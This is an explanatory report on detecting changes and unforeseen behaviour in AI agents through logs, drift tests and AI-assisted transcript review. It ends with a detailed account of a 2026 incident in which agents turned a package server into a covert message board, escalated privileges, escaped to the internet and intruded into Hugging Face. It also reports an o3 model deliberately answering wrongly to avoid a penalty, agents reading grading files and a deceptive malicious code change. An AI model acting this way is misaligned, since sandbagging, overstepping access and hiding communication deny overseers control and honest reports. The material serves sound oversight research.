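The alarm goes off on day 10, although no single day's count stood out. A rule based on single days more than three standard deviations above the baseline would have required a count of at least 34. Even if the average really had risen to 25, a count that high would occur on only about one day in twenty. Raising the alarm level would give the vendor fewer false alarms but delay the true ones.

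Counts of refusals are easy to model, but text is harder. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods often set their alarm levels by assuming that normal data follow a known or simple distribution, which is impractical for chatbot conversations. The paper instead uses a program that bets on how the data may have shifted. The rules ensure that the bets are fair or unfavorable if nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

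Alarm levels set for one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to long conversations with Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A second rule detected 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a vendor should recheck its alarm levels whenever it changes models. A worse problem appeared in the experiments with ordinary conversation history, where the decline began at the first turn and left no normal period to use as a baseline.

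A vendor that compares each month only with the one before, because customers and tools keep changing, can miss a slow drift. Suppose the agent's success rate on the 200 tasks rises by one percentage point a month. Each monthly change is well within the 5-point standard error, so no alarm goes off. After two years, the rate has risen from 40% to 64%, which is 4.8 standard errors above the first measurement.

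*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* formalises a trade-off in monitoring agents that learn from a changing environment. The monitor needs an adaptive baseline, but an adversary who changes an agent's behaviour slowly enough can then avoid detection. A vendor can reduce the problem by keeping two baselines, last month's for sudden changes and a fixed one for drift. The fixed one will raise more alarms over harmless changes, so somebody has to work out the cause of each alarm.

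### ChatGPT's changing answers in 2023

A large, statistically certain difference can still mislead, as an early and much-discussed use of repeated testing shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. They gave both versions of each model the same questions on eight kinds of task, with little randomness in the answers. The number of questions per task ranged from 50 for programming to 7,405 for research that took several steps.

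GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a difference of almost 16 standard errors. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply from July 2023, argued that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study had tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes using only prime numbers, 500 in all. The critics added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test of only primes, this change looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. The programming result had a similar flaw.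 The June version put extra text around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood, and the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

In the revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested the model on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March model did better than guessing, correctly identifying about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites. The June model called 98.7% of all the numbers composite.

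The difference between the two sets of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise. The critics used only products of two primes above 30. The March version seems to have been able to recognise easy composites but not hard ones.

Even so, the revised result does not show that GPT-4 lost an ability. The average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference to the June version's accuracy. A tester would have had to get the June version to write out the steps some other way to find out whether it could still do the task.

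The critics also argued that capabilities should stay mostly the same from one update to the next. In their view, models gain capabilities during pre-training, the long first stage that developers do not repeat, and later fine-tuning mainly changes behaviour. That assumption is less safe for agents, because their developers may train them extensively with tools and rewards after pre-training, as ROME's developers did.

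### Is the API still serving the same model?

Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were comparing, but a company that rents a model through an API, the interface through which its software sends requests, often has to trust what the provider says about which version it is using. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider could make, including further training, a new system prompt, and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. Researchers have developed tests that look for any difference in the outputs without measuring the quality of the answers.

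*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two answers differ. If answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do, the models are probably not identical. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in a typical case it detected about three out of four real differences.

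In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At the 5% error rate in their simulations, one or two of 31 unchanged services would fail the test by chance, so chance alone cannot explain 11 failures.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of text from different dates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It suggests that developers share the cost by setting up community observatories that collect such text automatically.

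Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record these values. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests from two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

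In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Testing a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the values the method requires.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about the earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of these said that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also compares each day with the day before, so it might miss a change made gradually enough over several weeks.

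These tests can date a change that the provider has not announced, but none of them can show that a model has become more capable. Quantizing a model, for example, changes its outputs and may make it slightly worse. A vendor could run the cheap test every hour and, when it raises an alarm, rerun its fixed tasks and mark the date in its usage records.

### What usage records show about agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions with Claude to study how independently agents work. It measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January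 2026.

Anthropic argues that greater model capability does not fully explain this rise, because the rise was smooth and a better model should have caused a jump at each release. Users were changing too. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Even an unchanged agent would work alone for longer with the more experienced users.

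After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat. Anthropic's possible explanations include a doubling of the user base by mid-February and a return from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. New users could lower the percentile even if the agent and the older users had not changed. Suppose one stretch of work in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes. If new users double the number of stretches and never let the agent run that long, the share falls to one in 2,000 and the percentile drops.

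Anthropic also measured its own staff's success rate with Claude by task difficulty. From August to December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is better evidence of improvement than the duration figures because it compares tasks of similar difficulty. But staff may have learned to give better instructions, and Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of the tasks. If an operator replaces the judging model, the measured success rate can change even if the agent stays the same.

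Srikumar and Nguyen present the rise in "action" tools from 27% to 65% as a change in the tools that agents use. These figures also come from usage data, but of a less direct kind. The primary source, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), measured each kind of tool's share of downloads. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public packages that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found download counts for 3,854 of those packages.

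A download shows that someone installed a package, but Stein had no record of whether an agent then called any of its tools. When a package held several tools, Stein counted one download as one use of each. The figures leave out private tools and many connectors built into chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools on offer, so much of their share of downloads came from popular packages, especially those for controlling a browser or a computer. The study is good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to act, but showing that any model has become more inclined to act would require records of tool calls.

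### Separating the model from everything around it

In spring 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. They were right, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) points out that the harness, not the models, was the cause. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much computation the model uses for thinking, because some users found the higher setting too slow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier thinking on every turn in some sessions, which made it forgetful. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers shorter, which, together with other prompt changes, reduced the quality of the code. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

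Anthropic writes that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It began investigating complaints in early March but could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the faults. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a test that sent prompts directly to the model would not have detected the faults. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anyone looking for a trend in the model's ability over those months would have to separate out the weeks with the faulty harness.

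A change in the mix of tasks can be just as misleading. Suppose the travel agent succeeds in 90% of easy bookings and 30% of hard ones. In January customers ask for 500 of each, so the overall success rate is 60%. In June they ask for 800 easy bookings and 200 hard ones, so the rate rises to 78%. The agent has not changed, but an analyst who had only the totals would report an 18-point improvement.

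Analysts can separate these causes if the record holds the right fields:

| What else may have changed | Fields that show it | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Pseudonym, number of earlier sessions, approvals | The same users before and after |
| Tasks | Complete input, or a label for type and difficulty | The same type and difficulty before and after |
| Tools | List of tools, tool versions, permissions | Only runs with the same tools and permissions |
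| Harness | Agent version, prompt version, effort setting, deletions from context | Old and new harness with the same model |
| Provider's service | Exact model that answered, time of each call | Outputs for fixed prompts before and after |
| The measurement | Version of the logging format and of any model that labels runs | Old runs, labelled again by the new method |

The last row is easy to forget. Wang and colleagues note that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. If the harness used to log a refused payment as an "error" and now logs it as "denied", the count of denials will jump even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

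When the vendor changes the model and the harness together, it can separate their effects by running the fixed tasks on all four combinations of old and new. Suppose the old model scores 40% in the old harness and 49% in the new one, while the new model scores 42% and 50%. The harness accounts for 8 or 9 of the 10 points of improvement, and with 200 tasks per combination, the 1 or 2 points from the model could easily be luck. The vendor can run this comparison only while the old model is still available.

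A staggered release gives the cleanest comparison in ordinary use. The vendor gives the new version to a random half of its customers and leaves the rest on the old one for a week. Both halves have similar users, tasks and tools, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the new version. The vendor needs to record only the agent version, in every run's opening record, and the outcomes it will compare.

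## How can reviewers find behaviour that nobody defined in advance?

A staggered release reveals differences between two versions of an agent only in the outcomes that the vendor chose to compare. Suppose the travel agent discovers that some airlines sell cheaper tickets to students and do not check until boarding, so it starts telling their websites that Ana is a student. Bookings and payments still succeed and prices fall, so everything on the vendor's charts stays level or improves. Ana learns of the problem only when the airline checks her student status at the gate.

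To find behaviour that nobody defined in advance, a person or a program has to read the runs. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collected the methods of British and American government testers and several research groups. They advise reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything, and choosing runs in which something looks odd. An agent may have found a shortcut if it succeeds in suspiciously few steps, or if it solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. The vendor might start with tickets that cost far less than the usual fare.

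### Searching for words

Keyword search works best on text that software writes in a fixed form, such as the error message "command not found". It also works when investigators already know what to look for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had to identify for METR the agents involved in July's intrusion at Hugging Face. A search for one storage path, which the agents had used to exchange messages, returned 1,196 transcripts.

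Keyword search works much less well on a model's own words. Dubois and colleagues noticed that agents were scoring unexpectedly low on a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. In some transcripts, an agent declined a step as "too dangerous". They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others, because models worded their refusals in many ways and the wording differed between model generations. An analyst who counted keywords over time could therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in behaviour.

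The vendor would have the same difficulty. It would search for "student" only if someone had already thought of false student claims, and that search would miss the runs in which the agent presents Ana as a pensioner or a resident of the Azores.

### Grouping similar runs

Reviewers can group similar conversations without a search term. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude. One model answers the same question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

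An algorithm called k-means then groups the conversations. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by measures such as the share of refusals.

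Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It identified the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but the test contained no unfamiliar behaviour for it to find.

Using Clio, Anthropic's staff found a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the group led staff to a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. Staff also used Clio to look for unexpected harms after Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer.

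The question asked at the start determines what the groups can reveal. If the vendor asks what each user wanted, the false student claims are hidden in a huge group titled "book a flight". If it asks what the agent told the airline about the passenger, they may form a group of their own. The analyst does not have to name the behaviour in advance, but still has to choose which aspect of the records to ask about.

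*AgentSpy* (2026) groups runs by what the agent did on the machine. It runs the agent in an isolated environment, records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts, and reduces each run to a graph of commands, files and hosts. These graphs distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. Runs that passed all their tests would have looked like ordinary successes to an evaluator who checked only the results, but 18% of them included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used for grading.

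The main weakness of grouping is that it can miss rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single extreme case. They also state that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. If the travel agent had made its false claim only once, k-means would have put that run in the nearest group.

### Having AI models read the transcripts

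An AI model can read each run separately, so it can notice something that happened only once. The research group Transluce released a tool for this, Docent, in March 2025. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. In one early example, Transluce reports, Docent brought up a run in which GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then produced nonsense about "chestnut facts", a phrase nobody would have searched for.

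Transluce no longer recommends simple search and clustering as the main approach, according to its *Search and clustering*. Its *Analysis Plans* describes a newer approach, in which a model first answers the same question about every transcript, for instance whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist, and why. A separate step then groups the answers by cause. The vendor could ask, "Did the agent tell anyone something about the user that the user had not told it?" That would cover students, pensioners and residents of the Azores, though somebody would still have to suspect false statements of some kind.

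The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a more open-ended tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating. CAISI says three models read each transcript using a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what does and does not count, and an "other" category. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to them. CAISI's published results count cases where the average confidence was at least 5.

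CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" reviewer models that flagged, for example, every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution, because staff could discard false alarms later but would never see cases the models missed. Comparing runs with the intended solution seems especially useful for finding unfamiliar behaviour, since staff only have to describe what should happen. The vendor would describe a normal booking, in which the agent passes on Ana's details exactly as she gave them, and ask the models to report anything else.

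Other researchers label every step of an agent's run. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool that attaches a quotation from the transcript to each label, so that people can check the label. The researchers used it on 32 runs of a programming agent, half of them successful, and obtained 2,289 labels, or about 72 per run. With so few runs, they could suggest a pattern behind the failures but not measure how common it was.

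### Checking by hand, then searching again

People have to check the runs that the AI reviewer flags and some that it doesn't, because checking only flagged runs would reveal its false alarms but not what it missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every category and from the uncertain cases, and labelling the samples without seeing the AI's answers.

They did much of this for their own refusal detector. After keyword search failed, they gave a model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts. The model chose the right category in 99.0% of them. For the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude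 Sonnet 4 as the detector, so it is unclear which model achieved these results.

The check also found that some agents had abandoned a challenge by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken, which the definitions had not covered. The researchers added this behaviour to their definition of an indirect refusal. A high score against the original definition would not have shown that it was too narrow.

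Human checks can also change how capable a model appears. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 13 models as airline customer-service agents. AI reviewers read the transcripts alongside the expected answers and judged whether each agent should have passed, and the researchers then checked each question. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share that a model could solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

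The models reliably solved about 10 of the 50 tasks, including 10 of the 25 without flaws, so they almost never solved a flawed task reliably. If a developer had repaired the tasks between two releases, the second model would have appeared twice as capable. The transcripts also showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy as to persuade Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

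Once reviewers have found and defined a behaviour, they can search old records for it if those records include content as well as metadata. People did this with SWE-bench, a programming test, after learning that agents could find the solutions in a project's version history. CAISI reports that outsiders could estimate how much the loophole had affected the results because the organisers had published the transcripts behind the leaderboard. The travel vendor could search its records for the first false student claim and the model version that made it. If an older version with the same tools also made such claims, the behaviour did not begin with the newer version.

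A repeat search should include some runs that were not used in the discovery. *Transect* (2026) warns that AI-assisted transcript analysis creates "significant researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices of question, definition and sample that can bias a result. A reviewer who asks twenty questions and reports the most striking answer has the same problem as a vendor who tests twenty measures. The vendor could use March's runs to find a pattern and April's to measure how common it is.

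### How many runs must someone read?

Reading a random sample works poorly for rare behaviour. Suppose 6 of 141,006 runs contain it, figures that come from an Anthropic review in 2026. A sample of 1,000 covers 0.71% of the runs, so each of the six has a 99.29% chance of being outside it. The chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4.2%

With 10,000 runs, the chance rises to 36%. For a 95% chance, reviewers must read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. This assumes that they recognise the behaviour whenever they see it. If they overlook one case in five, they must read about 69,000.

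Even if reviewers find nothing in 1,000 randomly chosen runs, they can be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. That could still mean up to about 420 cases among the 141,006.

Random samples remain useful for estimating common behaviour and for checking what other methods miss. To find rare cases, reviewers need to focus on the runs most likely to contain them, or have software read every run.

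### Why most alarms are false

Software that reads everything produces many false alarms when the behaviour is rare, even if the software is very accurate. Suppose a detector reads a million runs, of which 50 are true cases. It has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. On average, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
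|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 49.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,950 | 999,950 |

Precision is 49.5 / 1,049.5, or about 4.7%, so roughly 20 of every 21 alarms are false. The detector wrongly flags only a small fraction of harmless runs, but there are almost 20,000 harmless runs for every true case.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A person who reads the 1,050 flagged runs will find almost all the true cases, and each flagged run is over 900 times as likely to be a true case as a run chosen at random. But a vendor that automatically suspended the customers behind all 1,050 would mostly punish innocent people. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators looking for rare and serious actions to focus on missing as few as possible, since they can check the flagged runs by hand.

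A second AI reviewer can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its errors were as rare as the first reviewer's and independent of them, about one false alarm and 49 true cases would survive both checks, and precision would be 98%. If it repeated half of the first reviewer's mistakes, 500 false alarms would remain and precision would be 9%. Shared mistakes are plausible because some harmless material looks dangerous. For example, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures as harmful.

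Typical validation tests are also too small to show that a detector is accurate enough to find rare behaviour. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 400 harmless transcripts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 false alarms in a million runs. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. The refusal detector's excellent result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on something that happens once in 20,000 runs.

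Recall is even harder to measure. In the example, the detector misses one case every two million runs, so no realistic sample of unflagged runs would reveal it. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples when real ones are too scarce, but people can write only examples they have imagined. Recall is therefore unknown for behaviour that nobody has defined, and reviewers who find nothing should report what they searched for and how.

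### What the reasoning text adds

An agent can take the same actions in two runs for different reasons. Suppose the travel agent claims in both runs that Ana is a student. In the first, its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, includes "The student fare is €90 lower and the site does not check." In the second, it includes "Her email address is from a university, so she qualifies." The agent submits the same form each time, but its chain of thought suggests a deliberate false claim in the first run and a mistaken inference in the second, and the vendor would need a different remedy for each.

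Kirgis and colleagues report that, during a test, OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it would be penalised for performing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that it lacked the ability. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its answers looked the same as those of a model that had never considered underperforming, so the rejected plan appeared only in the reasoning text.

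An agent's reasoning can also give early warning. METR reports that one agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote "Could communicate via cache names!" in its reasoning before it left its first message for other agents. The agent had already been creating test folders in a shared cache, but a reviewer who saw only its actions might have taken this for ordinary technical work.

But reasoning text may leave out what influenced the model's choice. Turpin and colleagues reported such unfaithful explanations in 2023, and in 2025 Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor reasoning "new and fragile" (both cited by Dubois and colleagues). METR's investigators, who had access to raw reasoning in 2026, found it very informative about why agents joined the attack. However, many passages were hard to interpret without extensive context, and the investigators could not work out what some of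 them meant.

Models' reasoning may be becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI has said that monitorability, the extent to which a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Models can also sometimes avoid detection by monitors that read their reasoning.

A decline in monitorability makes model versions harder to compare. Suppose the old model makes 50 confirmed false claims a month and mentions its plan beforehand in 40 of them. The new model also makes 50 but mentions its plan in only 20, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would show the problem falling by half. The vendor can catch this error by identifying false claims from the agent's actions, then checking how often the reasoning mentioned the plan. A stated plan is strong evidence that something needs investigation, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing does,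 and it is weaker still if the share of false claims with a stated plan is falling.

### How far to trust AI reviewers

METR's investigation shows why people use AI reviewers and why they worry about them. Three people had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and report that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had without the agents.

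The AI reviewers made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, so there was again more text than the people checking the work could read closely.

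The AI reviewers also showed poor judgment. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reviewer's account did not make this deception clear. METR had a second AI reviewer look at the case, and that reviewer suggested that the first account might have been too severe because other agents had approved the action. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The same model was running about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no evidence that its reviewers had lied, but could not rule it out.

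Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reviewer, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is their response to the objection that using AI reviewers merely replaces the original problem with that of evaluating the reviewers.

This is persuasive for specific questions, and the refusal detector's results support it. METR's reviewers had the harder task of working out what mattered across more than a thousand transcripts and explaining it, without a fixed definition or a set of correct answers. Reviewers looking for unforeseen behaviour start with this harder task, and they can ask a specific question only after someone has found an example.

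Long transcripts are also harder to review. Dubois and colleagues recommend dividing them because models often miss details in the middle. But Ana's request may be at the beginning and the false claim forty steps later, so a reviewer given only one part cannot compare the two. The vendor could attach the original request and permissions to every part. Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how quickly reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

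AI reviewers are therefore better at finding leads than at settling what happened. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues similarly call for analysts to match each claim to supporting evidence and a way of validating it. For the travel agent, an analyst would trace the reviewer's summary to the quoted message, then to Ana's request and the form the airline received. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so a second opinion should come from a different model where possible. If the finding could lead the vendor to withdraw the agent or accuse a customer, a person should read the original run.

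## Have records revealed new behaviour in time?

A finding helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time to prevent harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI testers each discovered that agents they were running had targeted outside people or organisations. The agents had left records in every case, but detection took between three days and more than twelve weeks, and the reasons for the delay varied.

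### From a stray note to an outage

The July intrusion at Hugging Face has the most detailed history. OpenAI's August technical report begins that history well before July. OpenAI's agents worked in sealed environments and fetched software packages from a shared server, Artifactory. OpenAI intended the server only for packages, but agents could also leave files there, where other agents could find them. The earliest file they left dates from 20 April.

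On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on online documents the agent could not open. The agent kept trying for a long time, attempted to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent lacked a file it needed, guessed that agents elsewhere might have it, and left them a note asking for it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

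By 26 May agents were reaching the internet, partly by using what they had read on the board. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. The team seems to have been the first to notice, two weeks after the first note. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone, and the agents carried on for another month.

On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue.

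OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so its runs probably set off security alerts fairly often, and a network scan may have looked like part of the test. The responders had to compare the agents' actions with what the task permitted to see that it was not. The 26 May observation would also have helped them, because a second sighting of the board a month after the first would have been hard to dismiss as a quirk of one evaluation.

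Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought a rebuilt server online and told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet see the significance of the message board.

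The responders had fixed a server, but about two days later, on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board. Most of them were running an internal research model that had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, so rebuilding the server could not remove anything the model had learned from that board. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced such improvised communication and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. If so, slow detection during training not only allows harm in the meantime but also lets each rewarded episode make the behaviour more likely in the next.

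### The alarm that led back to Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI was unaware of the agents' behaviour until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory's access rights. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials,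 which linked the two investigations.

OpenAI therefore learned of the intrusion nine days after it began and 69 days after the first note on the board. It discovered the intrusion through a different attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the company might have needed Hugging Face to report the intrusion to it.

### Looking back through the training runs

After the incident, OpenAI had its models search millions of past training and evaluation runs, reading the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of the task more often as training went on. In one episode, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do so. The agent explored the machine, gained higher privileges, changed the time directly,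 and received its reward.

The review also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat during the training run, while more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. A count of all unauthorised messages would not have shown this rise. Analysts would have needed the content of the messages to distinguish a shared answer from a harmless note.

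This is fairly good evidence of a change in tendency, since OpenAI applied one method to the whole period. But the method relied partly on the agents' reasoning, so the count could also rise if the model merely became more open about its plans. OpenAI does not say whether the share of broken tasks, which seem to provoke probing, stayed constant. It also tuned the search to behaviour it had learned about from the incident. A reviewer in May would have had the same runs but not the same definitions, although someone could have thought of the category "attempts to reach something outside the task" beforehand.

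The review also suggests that a reviewer with little time should have looked at runs on tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. They make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47). Agents with larger reasoning budgets could also be more likely to take part in these discussions. A developer knows whether a run's task has ever been solved, and how large its reasoning budget is, before reading any of the run.

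OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which uses software to read agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". Data from those systems was first disclosed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have had to come by early on 10 July, about a day and a half after the new board appeared. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly and extensively.

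But this is OpenAI's own claim about something that did not happen, and the company has published no test of it. A fair test would include ordinary runs as well as those from the incident, to show how many false alarms would have come with the real one. The claim also assumes that people would have acted on an alert, but on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, they had a real one and let the evaluation continue.

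OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts may matter more than the earlier alarm, because it makes pausing the default. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders had to find a reason to stop the evaluation.

### What outsiders could establish

METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. AI agents did most of the analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for free, which was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

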